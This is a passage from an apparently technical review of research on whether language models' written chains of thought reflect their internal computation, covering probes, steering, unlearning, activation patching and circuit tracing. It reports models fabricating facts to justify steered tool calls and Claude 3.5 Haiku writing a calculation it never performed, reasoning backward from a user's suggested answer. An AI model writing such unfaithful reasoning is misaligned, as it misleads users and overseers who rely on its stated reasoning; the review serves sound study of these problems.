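Thresholds can hide even an effect that changes the answer. Basu and Chakraborty count steps as mattering only when necessity is above 20%, and they average necessity over all the sentences in a chain. Consider a chain of 11 sentences, the length of one of Claude Opus 4.6's medical explanations, in which only one sentence is indispensable. Its necessity is $1/11$, or 9%. A model that wrote only such chains would be classified as a scaffolding or decoration case, where steps don't matter, although deleting one particular sentence would change its answer every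 time. With one indispensable sentence in a longer chain, the average would be even lower. Claude's necessity on medical questions was 1.7%, which would average about one changed answer for every five questions if all its chains had 11 sentences. Reporting how many chains contain at least one necessary step would be more useful.

A small sample can also hide a real effect. If a step changes the answer in 5% of cases, an experimenter who tries 30 problems will see no change about one time in five ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$). Comparing separate groups takes far more data, nearly 700 problems in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

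Testing the same problems with and without the edit is more efficient, and *The Last Word Often Wins* does this with a sign test. The test ignores problems whose outcome stays the same and checks whether the rest changed more often in one direction than the other. If five problems change and all get worse, the two-sided $p$ is 0.06, and if six do, it is 0.03. An edit that spoiled five answers on Garcia's 60 synthetic problems and improved none would therefore not be significant at the usual 5% level, although it would have affected one problem in twelve. Studies that find no significant effect should report how large an effect they could have missed.

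Many experiments, including those by Jia and Mu and by Ye and colleagues, also use only problems that the model originally got right. This favors problems where the model needs its chain least. Suppose a model can answer half of a benchmark from the question alone, with 95% accuracy, and needs its reasoning for the other half, where it gets 40% right. It then answers 67.5% of the benchmark correctly, but only 20 of those 67.5 percentage points come from problems that need the chain. If corrupting the chain makes all of those answers wrong and changes no others, about 30% of the tested answers will change, even though the model needed its reasoning on 50% of the benchmark.

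The bias can also go the other way, because some correct answers are lucky guesses that any disturbance would change. Including the problems that the model got wrong avoids both biases, as long as the experimenter compares each new answer with the model's original answer rather than measuring accuracy, which stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another.

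## Evidence from hidden states and weights

All the tests described so far change a model's text and then look at its later text or its answer. If the answer stays the same, researchers often can't tell whether the model ignored the altered step or used it and recovered. With open models, they can also examine and directly change hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. This can settle some cases that text editing can't, but a hidden state, like a written step, can contain information that the model never uses.

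### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states, such as the answer the model will eventually give. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

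Training fits the probe's weights $w$ without changing the language model. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden state contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs. Researchers usually take the average hidden state $\mu_+$ of examples that have some property, subtract the average $\mu_-$ of examples that don't, and add a multiple of the difference:

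$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way.

A probe can predict a model's answer from information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. For example, suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are both high when the answer is Yes. The later layers use only $a$, and give Yes a logit of $2a$. A probe can predict the answer equally well from either number, but adding 5 to $a$ raises the logit by 10, while adding 5 to $b$ doesn't change it.

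Steering can also mislead, because adding a large vector in almost any direction may disrupt the model and change its answer. Experimenters therefore need to compare the effect of their vector with that of a random one of the same length.

Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B got none of their bracket problems right, yet a probe recovered the nesting depth of the brackets from the model's hidden states 82% of the time. They conclude that the model represents the structure of the problem but can't turn it into an answer. However, the chains in this task state the depth at every step, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the step, so it may simply be detecting a number just stated in the chain. Depth also isn't enough to solve the problem, since the next closing bracket depends on which kind of bracket is open.

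They also measured how much a corrupted step disturbs the hidden states in the middle layer. For each pair of problems, they calculated how similar the hidden states were, first with clean chains and then with corrupted ones, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the corruption left the pattern of similarities intact. Across the three models, the correlation was 0.18 to 0.25 for deductions about invented creatures, 0.42 to 0.48 for brackets and 0.55 to 0.57 for word problems.

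The models hardly differ on this measure, although the same corrupted deductions removed most of DeepSeek-Coder's lead for the right answer and increased Gemma's. The correlation seems to depend on the task and the kind of edit, and it is weak evidence of whether a model relies on the text. It also stayed stable past the reasoning horizon, which Ye and colleagues take to mean that the models keep tracking the problem without using the result. But corrupting a late step leaves most of the chain unchanged, so we would expect the hidden states to stay similar anyway.

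Another measure is the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the length of the path between them. This ratio barely changed over the chain for Gemma, and they suggest that Gemma's path is predetermined. But the ratio also barely changed for DeepSeek-Coder, which depended heavily on its chain in two of the three tasks.

### When the answer becomes readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early a model's final answer becomes available and whether a reader of the text could tell. They call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. At each point in a chain, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

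- a probe on the hidden states up to that point;
- a forced answer;
- a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the text so far and named the answer it had settled on, or replied "N/A".

Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer. The probe that worked used attention to combine the hidden states of all the tokens so far.

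On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was much lower at first and rose more gradually with all three methods. To summarize this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy of each method rose and averaged the difference over the chain:

| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
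| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe against monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer against monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

These figures are easier to interpret than they look. Let $p(t)$ and $m(t)$ be the accuracy of the probe and the monitor after a fraction $t$ of the chain. Averaging the difference in slope over the whole chain leaves only the two ends:

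$$\int_0^1 \big(p'(t)-m'(t)\big)\,dt = \big[p(1)-m(1)\big]-\big[p(0)-m(0)\big]$$

If both methods are equally accurate by the end, the size of the result is the probe's initial lead in accuracy. So 0.417 means the probe began roughly 42 percentage points ahead of the monitor, though not exactly, because the researchers smoothed the curves first. A score near zero doesn't guarantee that the text keeps up with the model, since a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would also score zero.

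The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1. It is weaker for GPT-OSS, though GPT-OSS's score on GPQA Diamond is still about half its score on MMLU.

The forced answers are the most useful part of this result because they show that R1 can produce many of its MMLU answers almost as soon as it has read the question, without a trained probe. This is close to a question-only control, and it confirms that MMLU is a poor benchmark for finding reasoning that R1 depends on.

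Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on four distillations of R1, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. It performed about equally well for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and best for R1. The gap between probe and monitor was smaller in the small models, which fits what Lanham and colleagues found about model size. However, the monitor caught up with the probe faster on R1's text than on the smaller models' text.

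### Idle steps or checks

If a probe can decode the answer from a model's hidden states at the start of the chain of thought, the model may not be using the rest of the chain. Or it may be using the rest to check the answer, which would stay the same if the check confirmed it.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the first word of reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. In another example, about Python syntax, the probe's probability for one option rose to 90% as R1 worked through the choices, so partway through, the probe's readings for the two chains would have been similar. At step 38, R1 took into account that the question specified Python 3 and changed its answer,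 and the probe's prediction changed with it.

The researchers also looked at backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They labelled 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains "high confidence" because the probe's reading stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. A roughly twofold difference doesn't support the abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. A simpler explanation for it is that hard questions produce both more doubt and more changes of mind.

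The definition also selects on the outcome. If the probe's confidence reading started high and R1 then caught a mistake, the reading would fall and the chain would usually leave the high-confidence group. The group is therefore mostly chains where any checking confirmed the answer, so it can't be used to determine whether checking is useless.

If backtracking changed which answer the model favored, or reported a change that had just happened, the backtracking and the change should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20% in the probe's reading within ten steps of backtracking. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written doubt tended to come before the jump. The results also changed substantially with the window and the threshold, so they don't establish which comes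 first.

Stopping early gives a rough measure of what the later steps contribute. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond at similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens on GPQA Diamond. R1 kept 97% of its original performance in both cases.

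If a model normally gets 90% of questions right, keeping 97% of that accuracy means getting 87.3% right, so errors rise from 10.0% to 12.7%, or by about a quarter. Most of the later text made no difference to the answer, but some of it prevented mistakes. A developer who wants cheaper answers to easy questions may accept the extra errors. But the average obscures the cases where the later text prevented a mistake, which are the ones that matter to someone who wants to know whether the model uses its checks.

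A more direct test would be to insert a sound objection into a high-confidence chain and check whether the probe's reading and the answer change. The closest existing evidence is Scalena and colleagues' experiment on gpt-oss-20b, in which late text could still affect the answer, though it usually didn't.

### Early in the layers

Basu and Chakraborty also claim that answers come early, but they measure this in layers instead of time. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state directly into a next-token prediction. On 15 GSM8K problems, the top prediction of a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation settled at layer 7 of 28. They conclude that the model's answer is fixed after a quarter of its layers, and that information from the chain arrives too late to affect it.

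Layer 7 is early within a single forward pass, but the chain of thought is already in the model's context when it gives its answer. The early layers at the answer position could have copied the answer from the chain of thought, so the result doesn't show that the model had an answer before it wrote its reasoning.

They also measured how much the answer token attended to the chain in three small open models, using 50 examples for each of five tasks. As a control, they shuffled the chain's sentences, which should make little difference if the model attends to the chain only because of its position. The gap between real and shuffled chains was 3 to 19 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, 5 to 15 for Qwen3-8B and 0 to 6 for Qwen3-0.6B. They count gaps of at least 7 points as a sign that the model processes the content, a threshold they chose after seeing the results.

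Shuffling is a sensible control, but it also moves the sentence that states the answer. A model that depends on that sentence being at the end of the chain would show a gap between original and shuffled chains even if it didn't use the argument. Attention to a sentence doesn't necessarily affect the answer, and neither does information in a hidden state.

### Decisions before the first word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler choice: whether a model will call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They applied a linear probe to the hidden state just before the first reasoning token in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

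The probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above one without. It dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction afterwards more than 80% of the time.

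This is good evidence that the choice is predictable, but it doesn't show that the model has already decided. Some prompts contain no tools, or only tools that don't fit the request, and the probe could be detecting such features of the prompt rather than a decision. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text would show how much the hidden state adds. Up to a fifth of the verdicts also changed during the reasoning.

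To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models with the difference between the average hidden states of cases with and without a tool call. At the strongest setting, the percentage of decisions that flipped was:

| | Qwen3-4B, thinking | Qwen3-4B, no thinking | GLM-Z1-9B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool call | 49 | 18 | 11 |
| When2Call, towards a tool call | 62 | 29 | 21 |
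| BFCL, away from a tool call | 26 | 20 | 58 |
| BFCL, towards a tool call | 53 | 27 | 79 |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the rates with thinking fall to 3% at weaker settings. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

When steering changed a decision, the reasoning usually changed to match. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen had made up facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

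Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models decide first and rationalize afterwards. But the steering experiment doesn't isolate the early decision. They calculated the vector from the moment before reasoning but added it while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so it could have changed the decision at the very end. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would test their claim much better.

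With steering, Qwen flipped more often with thinking than without it in all four cases, and about twice as often in three of them. This also suggests that the written reasoning does more than justify a decision the model has already made, since steering should otherwise work about as well without it. The vector may bias the reasoning, which then helps to cause the tool call, or longer output may give the vector more tokens to act on. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give the steered reasoning to an unsteered model. If that model also sets the volume to 100, the text is part of the cause, even if its argument is bad.

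### Two steering results that seem to clash

Zhao and colleagues report that steering can make a model use a reasoning step or ignore it. Jia and Mu report that they could read from a model's hidden states how it responds to an error, but mostly couldn't change that response. Both findings can be right, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

Zhao and colleagues built their vector from steps that scored at least 0.9 on the True Thinking Score and steps that scored 0. They then altered a step's numbers, added or subtracted the vector at that step's tokens in one layer, and forced the model to answer. Their "engagement test" uses cases where the model answers correctly despite the altered step. If adding the vector makes the answer wrong, they conclude that the model has started to follow the step. Their "disengagement test" uses cases where the altered step led to a wrong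 answer, and checks whether subtracting the vector restores the right one.

In the engagement test, steering flipped 55.5% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation's answers on AIME, while a random vector flipped 1.5%. Across three models and three sets of mathematics problems, steering flipped 9 to 54 percentage points more answers than a random vector did. The steering vector came from one of these sets and also worked on the other two.

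The disengagement results are weaker. The highest rate of restoring the right answer was 91.2%, for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME, but a random vector did so in 76.5% of the same cases. Across all nine comparisons, the advantage over a random vector was 6 to 39 points. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best, which raises the random baseline as well as the main result.

Even in the engagement test, a wrong answer doesn't have to be the one that follows from the altered step, so the vector may have caused some of the flips simply by disrupting the model's processing.

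Adding the vector raised attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32%. But directly boosting attention to the step flipped far fewer answers than adding the vector did in most of the engagement tests (9.3% for Qwen on AIME), so the vector probably does more than increase attention. On MATH, a vector derived from necessity scores alone flipped 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in the two tests, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% for one derived from the full score. This difference supports measuring sufficiency as well as necessity.

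They also applied the vector in cases where the model had ignored a correct self-check after they altered the earlier steps. At the best layer, the model then gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases. This figure also needs a random baseline, because random vectors often repaired wrong answers in the disengagement test.

Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to predict whether the model would bypass a planted error, correct it or follow it. The best probe for error propagation was right 86.2% of the time. Accuracy in distinguishing all three responses was 75.3%, only 8 percentage points better than always guessing the most common one.

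An earlier version of the three-way probe had reached 99.9% accuracy, because its labels came from simple rules and the probe could learn traces of them. Accuracy dropped to 75.0% when a language model relabelled the cases. Against human labels, the best bypass probe scored 66.7%, while labelling every case as bypass would have scored 60.6%. The probes can therefore detect the response, but not very clearly.

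They then added the error-propagation direction while Gemma continued its reasoning. Across 726 runs on bypass cases, the steered model never gave a wrong answer. Error-propagation cases stayed wrong about 94% of the time, and random directions did no better or worse. Combining eight directions changed 14 of 57 error-propagation cases (24.6%), but this was the best of 66 settings, so the true rate is probably lower.

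The main differences are:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Distillations of DeepSeek-R1, and Nemotron-1.5B | Gemma-2-9B |
| Target | Whether the model uses one step | How the model responds to an error |
| Source of the direction | Average difference between steps with high and zero scores | Weights of a trained probe |
| Layer | The best layer (15 to 22 worked well in Qwen) | Mostly layer 21 of 42 |
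| Outcome | A forced answer right after the step | The response after free continuation |

The outcome may matter most, because Gemma could recover in later steps. Steering could make it take in a wrong number without changing its final answer.

The source of the direction also matters. A probe's weights show what best separates two groups of examples, which later layers may not use, like the number $b$ in the example above. The size of the added vector could also matter. Jia and Mu added vectors of length 10 at most, whereas Zhao and colleagues added the full difference between two averages, and Esakkiraja and colleagues multiplied theirs by 12 or 30. Jia and Mu tried nine layers, but on examples that were mostly bypass, so error propagation may be easier to change at a layer other than 21. The obvious next experiment is to steer Gemma with the vector from high-scoring steps and record both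 a forced answer and a free continuation.

### Removing a step from the weights

Steering affects a single run of a model, whereas a test proposed by Tutek and colleagues in 2025 changes the model's weights. They take a step from a chain of thought and train the model to make the step's words less likely, a procedure called unlearning. Then they ask the original question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model had been relying internally on the knowledge in that step.

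This test removes the knowledge behind a step from the model, so it might show whether the text accurately describes the model's internal process, the second of the two links introduced at the start. Editing the text can't show this, as the 7 + 5 example demonstrated.

Unlearning can also damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the step. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, added two controls. In one, the model unlearns an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the other, it unlearns the original step with the words in random order, which keeps the vocabulary and destroys the meaning. On four sets of questions, the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed in:

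- 36.3% of problems with the original step;
- 24.7% with the shuffled words;
- 22.1% with the irrelevant sentence.

Well over half of the apparent effect also occurs when the model unlearns something unrelated. In one example, the model correctly chose eyeglasses as an object that refracts light, but changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long things take to decompose.

The scoring rule makes such accidents likely. A problem counts if the answer changes at least once across all the steps, with five rounds of unlearning per step. A six-step chain therefore has 30 chances to count. If each round had an independent 1% risk of changing the answer by accident, 26% of six-step problems would count ($1-0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$). The rounds aren't independent, but the larger number of chances in longer chains helps explain why scores rose with chain length, for both the controls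 and the real steps.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control from the original score, which leaves 14.2 points for the irrelevant sentence and 11.6 for the shuffled words. They acknowledge that this may not remove the side effects exactly. For instance, shuffled words still carry some meaning, so that control may subtract too much. Still, a positive difference is reasonable evidence that the step's content affects some answers.

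The differences were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that a larger model may have more routes to the same answer, which would be the same overdetermination problem inside the weights. They did not test this explanation, and they also used the 8-billion-parameter model's learning rates for the larger one. Zaman and Srivastava got higher figures from a weight-editing test than from replacing the chain with dots, and the difference may be partly a side effect of the same kind.

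### Moving hidden states between runs

Activation patching does not require retraining the model. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Unlike a steering vector, the patch is a state the model produced, though on a different prompt.

Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used patching to test individual steps. The experiment replaced the hidden states at a written intermediate result with those from a run in which that result was different. A patch counted as successful only if it changed the answer to the one that follows from the other result, so merely disrupting the model was not enough. In Qwen3-4B, patches succeeded for 76.9% of steps at the most responsive middle layer, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. Patching the underlying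 fact in the prompt succeeded 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as the facts behind them.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8% overall, but it fell from 68% on problems with two inference steps to 30% on problems with six. This goes against the usual pattern, in which smaller models depend more on their text. Perhaps the smaller model often fails to follow a long chain, so a patch to one step has nothing to change.

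Bhupatiraju concludes that text-editing tests overestimate how much models use their steps, especially on easy examples. Patching may instead underestimate it. Changing a written number affects the step at every layer, while a patch at one layer doesn't change the information that lower layers have already passed to later positions. The specific outcome makes 76.9% a convincing lower limit, and the result is some of the best evidence that a model can use most of the steps it writes.

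Patching can also test sufficiency. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes a hidden state from one token of a chain and places it at the end of a prompt that asks for only the answer. If the model then solves a GSM8K problem, that one state carried enough information to help it do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends this to chains that end in a wrong answer. A state from such a chain can still lead to the right answer, in which case the original run evidently contained useful information that the model didn't use well.

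Other experiments measure how much the answer depends on the chain's hidden states as a whole. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces them with states from a run without a chain and measures the fall in the answer's log-probability. As a placebo, it patches the same number of positions outside the chain. The placebo is essential, partly because the measure counts every increase as zero, so random changes of +0.2 and −0.2 average to a fall of 0.1 instead of canceling out.

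Improvement after a patch also doesn't prove that the patch carried the relevant reasoning. Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved a small set of internal features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. This raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), patches from a different problem also helped somewhat, though the study used only 32 word problems. Such patches may put the model into a general problem-solving state rather than give it a particular result.

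### Tracing real and invented calculations

Circuit tracing comes closest to showing where a written step came from. Researchers build a simplified stand-in for the model from components people can interpret, and trace which components contribute to each word. They then check these findings by suppressing some of those components in the real model.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on short arithmetic problems. When a problem involved the square root of 0.64, the model wrote 0.8, and the trace showed it doing the calculation it described. When a problem involved the cosine of a large number, which the model can't work out internally, it wrote down a value anyway, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. In a third version, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got a final answer of 4. The model wrote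 that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had worked backward from the user's 4 to find a value that would produce that answer.

A perturbation test might well miss the difference between the first case and the third. If an experimenter changed the written 0.8 to 0.6 and the model answered 3, the step would count as computational in both cases. The model would be using the number it wrote, but in the third case the text would be wrong about where the number came from. As Jia and Mu point out, circuit tracing takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples, so it can't yet show how often models invent a step and then rely on it.
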